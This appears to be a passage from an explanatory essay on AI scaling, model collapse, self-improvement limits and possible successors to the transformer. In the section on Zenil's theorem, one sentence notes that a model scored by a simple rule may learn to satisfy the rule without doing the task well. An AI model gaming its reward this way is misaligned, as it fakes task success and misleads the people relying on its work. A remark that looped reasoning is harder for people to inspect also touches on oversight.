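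That can't continue forever on a fixed set of problems, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study the curve and found that it was S-shaped, with accuracy rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Some changes to the training method only made the rise faster, while others raised the final level. A flat curve in one run may therefore mean that the developer needs harder tasks or a better method, not that reinforcement learning can't produce further gains.

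Its main weakness is that it needs a reliable check. Without one, a model can generate its own training signal, for example by treating its most common answer as correct. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such training reliably improves on the original model but then levels off well short of what training with correct answers achieves.

### More computation for each answer

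A developer can also spend compute when the model answers, through a longer chain of thought or through several attempts. On the same AIME problems, o1's results were:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 74% |
| Most common answer of 64 attempts | 83% |
| Best of 1,000 attempts, chosen by a learned scoring program | 93% |

The first 64-fold increase cut failures from 26% to 17%. This is expensive, and the developer pays the cost again for every question, whereas it pays for training once. The expense makes sense for a valuable problem that needs few attempts, such as an open question in mathematics, but not for a request to rewrite an email.

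*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested repeated attempts at fixing real software bugs. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt, and in 250 attempts it found a working fix for 56%. If every bug had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed each time, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, but some bugs were far too hard for the model. Repetition helps with problems that a model can sometimes solve, and the rest require a better model.

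These routes also feed into each other. A developer can spend heavily to find good answers, check them, and train the next model to produce them directly, so that the next model starts from a higher level. But the training data now comes from a model, and repeating the process might damage the models.

### How training on generated data goes wrong

Model collapse can happen even if every model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose an image generator's pictures vary in brightness, with a variance of 1. A second model trains on 100 of these pictures and reproduces their distribution exactly. The 100 pictures are slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so their variance is only 0.99 on average. If each later model trains on N pictures from the one before, each generation keeps an average of 1 − 1/N of the variance. With 100 pictures per generation, the expected variance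 is 0.37 after 100 generations and below 0.01 after 500. By then the pictures are almost equally bright, at a level determined by chance.

Rare subjects disappear first. A subject that appears in one picture in a thousand has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. Once a model has lost it, no later model in the chain can get it back.

With a million pictures per generation, halving the variance in this way would take almost 700,000 generations. Real models collapse much faster because each one adds its own errors, which the next learns as if they were real data.

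Shumailov and colleagues showed this with text in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole collection, trained the next model on that, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

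Alemohammad and colleagues found the same problem in pictures, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023). When image generators learned only from faces made by earlier generators, faint grid patterns grew stronger with every generation. Choosing only the best-looking pictures for training kept the quality high but made the faces less varied. Adding the original photographs to each round of training slowed the decline, and adding enough new photographs each time prevented it.

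### Replacing real data or adding to it

In most of these experiments, generated data replaced some or all of the real data, whereas on the internet, new text is mostly added to the old. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two cases. In a simple statistical model, if each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data is instead added to everything that came before, the error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, so it never exceeds 1.65 times its size after the first generation. In experiments, small language models, image models and models of molecules collapsed when data was replaced but not when it accumulated.

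Accumulated data still does some harm in this model, since the error becomes 64% larger. That may be why the photographs in the face experiment only slowed the decline. But this loss of quality is limited, unlike collapse, and developers can reduce it further by filtering out bad examples.

New real data is even more useful. The brightness example shows how little is enough to prevent complete collapse. Suppose each generation trains on 100 pictures, and a certain number of them, on average, are new photographs:

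| New photographs among the 100 | Variance kept in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 10 | 95% |

Real models also make errors that this example leaves out, so they would need more.

### Zenil's theorem

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, uses collapse to argue more generally that AI cannot improve itself without limit. At each generation t, a share α_t of the training signal comes from outside the model and the rest from the model's own output. The next model learns to match this mixture. Zenil's theorem is that if α_t shrinks towards zero, the models lose variety and drift away from the real data. The proof relies on the effect in the brightness example and on the accumulation of small random errors, which nothing corrects once the outside signal is gone.

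Zenil says explicitly that this doesn't prove AI can't improve itself, although Web Directions describes a widely shared blog post that claimed it did. If the outside share stays above some fixed level, the theorem doesn't apply, and in the idealised case the models approach the real distribution instead.

Zenil and co-authors also corrected the condition in a later version of the paper. If each model matches its training mixture perfectly, the gap between model and reality shrinks by the factor 1 − α_t in each generation. With outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and after 99 generations only 1% of the gap is left. The models converge on the truth even though the outside share shrinks towards zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the gap remains forever. The gap closes if the sum of the shares grows without limit;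 otherwise, part of it remains.

This corrected version ignores sampling errors. If every generation trains on the same number of examples and the share of real data keeps shrinking toward zero, each generation eventually gets less than one real example, and variety is lost. The original condition is therefore closer to the truth for samples of fixed size, though developers don't have to keep the size fixed.

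Most methods that developers actually use bring in outside signal, so they violate the theorem's condition:

- Fresh text, photographs and user feedback bring in new information about the world.
- Unit tests show whether a program written by the model works.
- A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules, whatever the model considers likely.
- In self-play, the rules of a game decide who won. AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way without any human games.

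Zenil argues that truly autonomous AI would need less and less outside signal, and would therefore satisfy the condition. But a system that doesn't depend on people can still get signal from the world. For example, a proof checker can reject a false step and a laboratory robot can report a failed experiment, both without human help.

His argument is stronger for tasks that have no such check. In open-ended writing or reasoning, another trained model often scores the output, and it can share the errors of the model it scores or drift along with it. If a simple rule is used instead, the model may learn to satisfy the rule without doing the task well. Generated data is therefore a much safer substitute for human data in mathematics and programming than in fiction or personal advice, where human readers still have to supply most of the outside signal.

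## Is another leap like the transformer likely?

Another leap is possible, but one past example is too little to base a forecast on. By December 2026 no design had clearly beaten the transformer, and the alternatives used in large models mostly kept some attention and made it more efficient. A proof from September 2026 seemed to limit how efficient attention could get, but it depended on a conjecture that AI models disproved a month later.

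### What Altman and two of the transformer's inventors expect

In March 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find" that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. He suggested using AI to look for it. Marcus called this a "significant retrenchment" from Altman's earlier claim that OpenAI knew how to build human-level AI (*Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*).

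That reads too much into the remark, since someone can expect a better design and still expect the current one to keep improving. Altman later defended scaling at Stanford, saying, "Betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided to me," according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He was answering critics such as LeCun, who has called language models a dead end. But Altman also said that on very long tasks requiring a lot of judgment, the models "seem much worse than people".

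Two of the eight researchers who wrote the 2017 paper disagree about where to look for the next leap. Llion Jones told a conference in October 2025 that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers (VentureBeat, *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*). He thinks pressure from investors and competitors has narrowed research. He recalled that before 2017 researchers kept making small improvements to recurrent networks, until the transformer suddenly made that work seem irrelevant. He worries that the field is repeating this pattern while "there might be a breakthrough just around the corner". Jones co-founded Sakana AI, which explores alternatives to transformers, so he has an interest in this view.

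In *Learning Powerful Models*, a talk at OpenAI, where he works, Kaiser (2025) describes three steps: recurrent networks, transformers and reasoning models. Reasoning models usually kept the transformer, but developers trained them differently. Before reasoning models, models solved about 35% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the trend suggested that reaching 60% would take hundreds of trillions of weights. Having models write out their reasoning made such a large model unnecessary. Kaiser now thinks the main problem is learning from tasks without checkable answers, and he is "not sure the solution to them lies in like the architecture".

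The record since 2024 fits Kaiser's account, because reinforcement learning sped up progress without a new architecture. But it doesn't show that Jones is wrong, since he complains that few people are looking for one.

### Hybrids with a fixed-size memory

Attention stores a key and a value for every token in the text so far. For a model with 70 billion weights and a text of a million tokens, these take up about 320 gigabytes, according to Dubach's March 2026 blog post *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. Linear attention and the closely related state-space models use a fixed amount of memory, however long the text gets.

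In a tiny example, each key has two entries and each value is one number. For each token, the simplest version multiplies the key by the value and adds the result to the memory:

| Token | Key | Value | Memory, simple version | Memory, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 5 | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 8 | (5, 8) | (5, 8) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | (11, 16) | (5.36, 8.48) |

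To look up the second value, the layer takes the dot product of the memory and the query (0, 1). After two tokens it gets 8, which is right. After the third token the simple version gives 16, because the new key overlaps with the old one.

The corrected version follows the "delta rule". Before storing the third value, it computes what the memory already returns for that key, 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4, and then stores only the missing 0.6. The second value now comes back as 8.48, much closer to 8. But a fixed-size memory still can't store an unlimited number of facts exactly.

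These memories resemble the hidden state of an LSTM, but their updates are simple enough for a chip to process a whole training text in parallel. In 2024 researchers at Nvidia compared the designs by training models with 8 billion weights on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure state-space models were worse than the transformer at copying information from the prompt. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests by an average of 2.65 points, which is a useful gain but not a leap.

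Several companies have released hybrids. Dubach reports that AI21's Jamba has one attention layer for every seven state-space layers, and that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has one for every three layers of linear attention. Jamba processes text three times as fast as Mixtral, a transformer. But a model that keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers does a quarter of the comparisons that a full transformer does, so the computation it needs still grows with the square of the text's length.

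Results at larger scale are mixed. In January 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released a hybrid with 456 billion weights, but returned to full attention for its next main model that October. MiniMax said hybrids had looked as good as full attention in small tests, but larger hybrids were worse at multi-step reasoning.

### Sparse attention and SubQ

Sparse attention keeps the keys and values but uses only the most relevant ones. In DeepSeek's version, from late 2025, a small "indexer" gives every earlier token a rough score, and the model then applies ordinary attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, the model makes about 62 times fewer ordinary attention comparisons. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so the total computation still grows with the square of the text's length, but much more slowly at first.

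DeepSeek tested this on a model with 671 billion weights, far larger than most experiments with new designs. It trained the sparse version from an existing model, and the two had similar benchmark scores. The change made the model cheaper, with DeepSeek roughly halving its prices, according to Verdict, a business technology site.

Subquadratic, a small company in Miami, claims that its model SubQ also avoids the quadratic cost of choosing the tokens, which would allow inputs of 12 million tokens. Verdict describes the claim as unverified. A former OpenAI researcher suspected that SubQ was an existing open model retrained to use sparse attention, and Subquadratic has since conceded that it didn't train the model from scratch.

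The data firm Appen tested SubQ and reported near-perfect retrieval from inputs of 6 and 12 million tokens, and coding scores close to the best models'. SubQ therefore seems to be a real product that handles very long inputs. But retrieval is an easy case for sparse attention, because only a few tokens matter. A harder test would be a question whose answer depends on thousands of passages.

### Reasoning without words

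A reasoning model has to write each intermediate result as tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one token can carry at most about 16 bits. The list of numbers that the network computes before choosing the token might have 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or about 65,000 bits. Looped models send that list through the same layers again and produce text only at the end. Each loop adds successive stages of computation, so looping is another way around the fixed depth of a forward pass, but it makes the reasoning harder for people to inspect.

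In 2025 Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues found that running a few layers several times worked nearly as well on addition and other reasoning tasks as an ordinary network with a separate layer for each step. This reuse, called looping, saved weights but not computation. Another looped model from that year, by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, had 3.5 billion weights and trained on 800 billion tokens, which is large for an experiment but small compared with leading models.

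The company Pathway has made the boldest recent claim for this approach. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 150 million weights that stores examples in a fixed-size memory and then reasons in loops. Given two attempts at each of 400 public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, it solved 29.5% at a computed cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. Each puzzle requires finding the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported that the system cost up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model.

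That model was GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, which scored 34.2%. The comparison isn't a fair test of the two architectures. Pathway trained its system on this kind of puzzle, while Luna is a general language model. Pathway also counted only the cost of renting a chip, whereas OpenAI's price may include profit. A fair test would train a transformer of the same size on the same puzzles.

Researchers from Bielik AI and New York University reproduced the score without access to the weights, but they are co-authors of the paper. Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret, so other groups can't rebuild the system to find out why it works.

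The paper's experiments show a familiar weakness. In one, the system learned to sort short rows of bars by height but didn't learn a rule that worked at any length. It saw examples with two to four bars, then got almost everything right with up to five bars, 29 of 36 puzzles with six, and only 1 of 24 with eight. When the researchers added an example with eight bars, it solved 13 of 24.

### Text diffusion

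Diffusion models can generate text as well as images. A text diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time, over a number of rounds. This can be very fast. Dubach puts Google's Gemini Diffusion at 1,479 tokens per second.

Filling several blanks at once can produce combinations that don't fit together. Suppose the next two words after "She lives in" should be "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. A model that chooses each word independently will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. It can avoid this by choosing one word first, but then it needs another round and loses some of its speed.

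LLaDA, a text diffusion model with 8 billion weights, performs about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size, according to Dubach. It also beat GPT-4o on tasks that require recalling text in reverse order. In a fairer comparison, its developers trained conventional models on the same data and found that the two approaches improved at similar rates as compute grew. A later version had 100 billion weights, but its developers converted it from a conventional model. LLaDA still uses a transformer to fill in the blanks, so it changes the order in which a model writes but not the architecture.

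### Must attention take quadratic time?

An attention layer that compares n queries with n keys makes n² comparisons. Its output is much smaller, so an algorithm might be able to skip most of the comparisons. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, September 2026) proves that, if a well-known conjecture is true, no algorithm can be much faster on every input, even if it only approximates the output.

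They assumed that all the values are between 0 and 1, so an algorithm that always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. They showed that guaranteeing any smaller error, even 0.49, would take nearly n² steps. The result applies when the keys are long enough and their entries large enough. Below that point, researchers already know fast algorithms with tiny errors.

The argument has four steps:

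1. Take two collections of n strings of 0s and 1s. The task is to find a string in each collection such that the two differ in as few places as possible, or nearly so.
2. Turn one collection into queries and the other into keys, so that similar strings get high scores. Softmax exaggerates high scores, which makes it possible to find a close pair from the layer's output.
3. A fast algorithm for attention would therefore find close pairs quickly. By a 2018 theorem of Aviad Rubinstein, that would also give a fast algorithm for satisfiability, the problem of finding yes-or-no values that make a logical formula true.
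4. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) rules this out. It holds that, for formulas with long enough clauses, no method is much better than trying every combination of values.

A related proof, in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025), uses a problem called orthogonal vectors. Satisfiability can be turned into this problem by splitting a formula's m variables into two halves, each with 2^(m/2) possible settings. Each setting gets a list with a 0 for every clause it satisfies and a 1 for every clause it doesn't. Two settings together make the formula true if their lists never have a 1 in the same place. Checking all pairs takes about 2^m comparisons. An algorithm that could search N lists on each side in N^1.9 steps instead of N² would need only about 2^(0.95m) steps, which would contradict SETH.

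But SETH is false, because it implies a weaker conjecture that has been disproved, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, satisfiability takes exponential time even when each clause has only three variables. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 26 October 2026 that their AI models had disproved ETH. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes less than exponential time, and that the proof assistant Lean has checked a slightly weaker version that still refutes ETH.

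The theorem about attention remains correct as an "if" statement, but it no longer gives a reason to think that attention needs n² steps. Attention may still need that many, because a fast algorithm for satisfiability doesn't automatically provide one for attention. The orthogonal vectors problem could also still be hard, since the argument above works in only one direction. Researchers could recover some of the limits by directly assuming that this problem is hard. The new method for shortest paths by Alman and Vassilevska Williams doesn't settle the question either, because it refuted different conjectures.

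Many other results face the same problem. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. In March, Dubach had cited an earlier quadratic limit as part of the evidence for a ceiling on the transformer, claiming that "the ceiling is proved". He noted that the limit depended on a conjecture, which turned out to be false seven months later.

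Even a proof that didn't rely on conjectures would have been about the computation needed in the worst case, and it wouldn't limit the quality of the text a model can write. Haverbeck and colleagues conclude that fast methods have to use patterns in the data, as sparse attention does.

### A wager that ends on 1 January 2027

Jonathan Frankle, of Harvard, bet Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech, that a "Transformer-like model" would still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, according to *Is attention all you need?*, Manifold's prediction market on the wager.

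Rush took his side because he was interested in S4, an early state-space model, and wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still find something radically new. But in a CS224U podcast episode (2022), he said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Companies plan very large training runs years ahead, he explained, so they avoid risky designs. Chipmakers then build hardware that suits transformers, which makes it harder for an alternative to catch up. He described the bet as being as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

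With less than a month left, Frankle will almost certainly win. Dubach cites a survey that found only transformers among the ten best models on every major benchmark. In November 2025, the 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave transformers a 98% chance. On Manifold's play-money market, Frankle's side had only a 64% chance in April 2026.

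Unclear terms may explain some of that difference. A trader who asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models reported that they count as transformers if the experts are transformers. The traders also discussed Jamba, where most layers have no attention, and the published wording doesn't make clear whether it counts. On the podcast, Rush wasn't sure whether diffusion models with transformer blocks count, and said he would have to ask Frankle.

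Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* has a clearer rule. A new design counts only if it is at least as different from the transformer as the transformer is from recurrent networks. Most hybrids would probably fail that test, because they are still recognisable as modified transformers. Hybrids could therefore gradually replace much of the transformer before any design passed the test.

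### One success and many failures

The transformer's arrival in 2017 is weak evidence of how often such leaps happen. If leaps come at random at a constant average rate, and there was exactly one between the introduction of the LSTM in 1997 and 2026, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one leap every 1,100 years to about one every five years. The chance of another within five years could then be anywhere from 0.4% to 62%.

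The assumptions are also doubtful. Far more people and money are available for the search now than in 2017, though Jones argues that most of those people work on the same design. The count also depends on what qualifies as a leap. Kaiser includes reasoning models, which would put only seven years between the last two leaps, but reasoning models weren't a new architecture.

The writer Gwern compiled a list of about 95 papers on ways to fix or replace attention, and in mid-2023 he judged that none had replaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches. If each paper were one attempt with the same independent chance of success, that many failures would still be compatible with a chance as high as 3% per paper. At that rate, the same number of new attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

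Most of the papers on the list aimed to make attention more efficient, so they are a poor sample of attempts to find something better. Some of the failures were also temporary. S4, a state-space model, is on the list, and state-space models are now part of several commercial hybrids.

Small tests can miss a good design if its advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's seems to have done. Suppose a new architecture needs twice as much compute as a transformer at 10^19 operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase. It would match the transformer at 10^20 operations and be 64 times as efficient at 10^26. A laboratory that tested it only at 10^19 would probably abandon it. MiniMax had the opposite problem with its hybrids, whose weakness appeared only in larger models.

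### AI in the search for a successor

AI systems can now run many more experiments than people can. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released AutoResearch, a 630-line program in which an AI agent changes the code for training a small model, runs it for five minutes, checks the result and tries again. It can run nearly 300 experiments a day. Dubach reports that the agent found about 20 improvements to code that Karpathy had already carefully tuned. The improvements also worked on larger models and reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%.

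Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to write and improve programs, made part of Gemini's training code 23% faster. This reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because that part took up little of the time. Both systems made existing transformers more efficient but did not find a successor to them.

The disproof of ETH is better evidence that AI can find something experts have missed. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the hypothesis more than 25 years earlier, and many researchers had relied on it. But Lean can check a proof as soon as an AI model has written it, and nobody has a comparable test for an architecture. The only way to be sure a design works at the largest scale is to train a very large model.

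That makes five-minute experiments better suited to finding small improvements than to finding another transformer. An agent could train each promising design at several sizes and measure how quickly its loss falls. But each test would need far more compute, and the forecast for a leading model would still be an extrapolation. AI will probably increase the number of ideas researchers can try, but the number they can test at full scale will still depend on how much compute companies will risk on an unproven design.
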